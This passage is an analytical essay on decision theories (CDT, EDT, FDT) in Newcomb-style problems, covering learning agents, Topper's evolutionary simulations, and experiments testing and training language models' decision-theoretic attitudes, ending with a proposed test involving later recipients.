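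Suppose the predictor foresees the learner's actual choice, including the result of any coin the learner tosses. The learner gets 10 every time it takes one box and 5 every time it takes both, so it learns to take one. It learns this even though the predictor filled the box beforehand, because its record of choices and rewards would look the same if taking one box made the money appear. That record fits a learner that follows EDT as well as one that follows CDT with a mistaken idea of what its acts cause.

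Now suppose the predictor fills the box if the learner took only one box last time. Taking one box loses 5 now and gains 10 in the next round. A learner that keeps track of its last choice will therefore come to take one box if 10γ is more than 5, or γ is above 0.5. The predictor is simply responding to a choice it has observed, so a patient follower of CDT would do the same.

| What the predictor responds to | What the learner's record shows | What the learner comes to do |
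|---|---|---|
| The actual choice | One box earns 10 and two earn 5 | Take one box |
| The previous choice | One box loses 5 now and gains 10 next time | Take one box if γ > 0.5 |
| The current probabilities | Two boxes always earn 5 more | Take both, if it keeps experimenting |

If the next full box belongs to someone else, a learner whose reward is its own winnings loses 5 by taking one box and never receives the 10. It will learn to take both boxes, however patient it is. To change this, its designers would have to add *w* times the next participant's winnings to its reward, and *w* would need to be above 0.5 even with almost no discounting. Experience can teach the learner how its choices affect later recipients, but not how much weight to give their winnings.

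Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn because the cost and the gain fall in different rounds. Suppose the predictor tosses a new coin each round. After tails, the learner loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. The $10,000 comes only after heads, when the learner has no decision to make. A learner that judges each act by what follows in the same round will stop paying. The prizes will then stop too, but nothing in the learner's record will connect their loss to its refusals.

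If the predictor goes by past payments, a patient learner with a good enough memory could discover that paying leads to later gains. If the predictor responds to the current policy, the learner would have to compare whole policies, for example by paying for a thousand rounds and refusing for another thousand. With a perfect predictor, it would then find that paying earns more on average. Bell and colleagues describe earlier work on learners that assign values to policies in this way, and such a learner would also take one box in their Newcomb problem. But Nesov's original predictor tosses one coin and never returns. An agent who sees tails never observes the gain, so it could not learn to pay from its own experience.

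In infra-Bayesianism, a more ambitious approach, the learner considers hypotheses that describe only part of how the world behaves, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result. Its proponents claim that in repeated problems it would earn as much as FDT is supposed to, provided, roughly, that nothing depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. This condition fails if the driver in the desert predicts perfectly, because someone who would refuse to pay never reaches the cash machine, but it holds if he is right 99% of the time, because he then rescues a few refusers by mistake.

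### Theories that compete for offspring

A population can also adapt without any of its members learning, if the successful ones leave more copies of themselves. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated followers of FDT and CDT this way. In each generation, each of 10,000 agents played 100 one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas with randomly assigned partners. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one agent defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Then 1% of the agents reproduced, with high earners most likely to do so, and 1% died, with low earners most likely to. Another 0.1% switched to a random type.

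At the start, a third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT recommends in this game. Each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Under these conditions, FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents went on to dominate the population.

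This depended on how well they could recognise each other. A follower of FDT gains 3 by cooperating if the other agent also follows FDT and has received the same signal, because they will then choose alike. Otherwise it loses 3, so it should cooperate only if the chance of such a match is above one half. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, that chance is about 51% if the signal is right 65% of the time, and 45% if it is right 60% of the time. Likewise, in Topper's simulations, followers of FDT always defected and did no better than followers of CDT when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, but they eventually took over when it was right about 65% of the time.

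Topper also tested agents on the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT followers average 9,910 and CDT followers average 1,100, so FDT spread quickly, even when the whole population started with CDT. When Topper drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs.

In the last game, agents tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population levelled off at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result depends a good deal on how Topper modelled the CDT agents, which ignored one another when they estimated the average. Topper concedes that this is "perhaps rather shallow".

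Topper's design also determined much of the outcome in the other games. No agent learned its theory or found out from experience that others of its type would choose as it did. Topper programmed the followers of FDT to assume this, and the assumption was true because they shared a program. The choice of predictor also mattered, since followers of CDT would have spread instead if the population had kept meeting the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, who rewards people for being disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

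Topper hoped such a contest would dissolve some of the philosophical questions about rationality. But Schwarz could accept every one of these results, because he already agrees that people who take one box leave richer and denies only that this makes their choice rational. In the simulations, an agent's number of offspring depended only on its own earnings, not on any benefit to others, so a type of agent that gave up earnings to improve other agents' offers would have become less common, unless the beneficiaries were mostly of the same type.

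### Tests on language models

Language models learn from text before they learn from rewards, and the text includes arguments about Newcomb's problem. Researchers at Redwood Research created DTBench, the main test of how well models handle such problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of the 537, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box.

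*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of the 407 questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. A model with that score can evidently reason well about predictors and copies, but we can't tell from the score which theory it favours.

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) mentions this finding and reports an experiment in which nine language models played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku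 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and not at all at 100%.

Probably not all the models were weighing evidence about the other player. Two also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, and three cooperated in some games after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. In their written reasoning, which is better evidence of their motives, the models treated their own payoff as important in every setting and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare. If a model cooperates because it expects to gain, that motive gives it no reason to help a later recipient who can't benefit it in return.

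Another experiment in 2026 tested whether training could change a model's attitudes. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. In many of them, two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got nothing, and a lone defector got 2 while the other player lost 1. The model produced 16 answers to each dilemma, and the researchers scored each answer by how it would do on average against the other 15. The training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

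Suppose eight of the 16 answers are to cooperate. A cooperating answer faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages

(7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07.

A defecting answer faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07.

Training therefore favours defection, although a group that always cooperates averages 1 and a group that always defects averages 0. The other copies serve the same role as Bell and colleagues' predictor, because their choices reflect the model's current policy and stay fixed while training compares one answer with another.

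After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the model answered yes in 0 of 20 tries before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

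Training had not given the model any new argument for CDT. If the researchers had scored each answer against a copy that gave the same answer, cooperating would have earned 1 and defecting 0, and training would have pushed the model away from CDT. They designed the experiment to produce the effect as easily as possible. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games just like these, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more general settings.

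### What a test with later recipients would need

None of these experiments varies what happens to later recipients. Bell and colleagues vary how the world responds to the learner's own policy; Topper varies the payoffs, prediction accuracy and starting population; and Kundu and colleagues vary how alike the players are. Cooper and colleagues say DTBench covers predictions of a model's own behaviour and dealings with near-copies, but they report no separate score for effects on third parties.

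A test could use the sandstorm version of the desert case, in which the driver would have rescued the traveller anyway. The model would decide whether to pay the driver $1,000 in five variants. In four, the next traveller's rescue is connected to the payment as before, through the driver's record for Omar, his notebook for Lena, shared reasoning for Pavel and a shared region for Ruth. In the fifth, there is no next traveller. If the model cares enough about strangers, it should pay only in Omar's variant under CDT, in Omar's, Lena's and Pavel's under FDT, and in all four variants with a next traveller under EDT. In the fifth, it should refuse under all three theories.

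With the figures we used earlier, "enough" means a *w* above about 0.102. Researchers would have to measure *w* separately, for instance by asking whether the model would give up $1,000 to get a stranger $9,800 for certain. Otherwise they couldn't tell a model that follows CDT from one that gives others too little weight. They would also need the version in which nobody comes later, because a model might pay just to keep its promise. The prediction for EDT also assumes that the model has not already worked out what it will do. Since Parfit's hitchhiker appears in models' training data, the stories would need unfamiliar settings.

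Answers to such stories would show a model's present habits. To find out what a model would learn from experience, researchers would have to train it on many rounds of each story, with *w* times the later traveller's gain included in its reward. Bell and colleagues' result suggests that, if *w* were high enough, a value-based learner that kept experimenting would learn to pay for Omar's sake. In Lena's case, it would learn to refuse if the driver's notebook recorded its current probability of paying, but to pay if the notebook recorded a correct prediction of its actual choice in each round.
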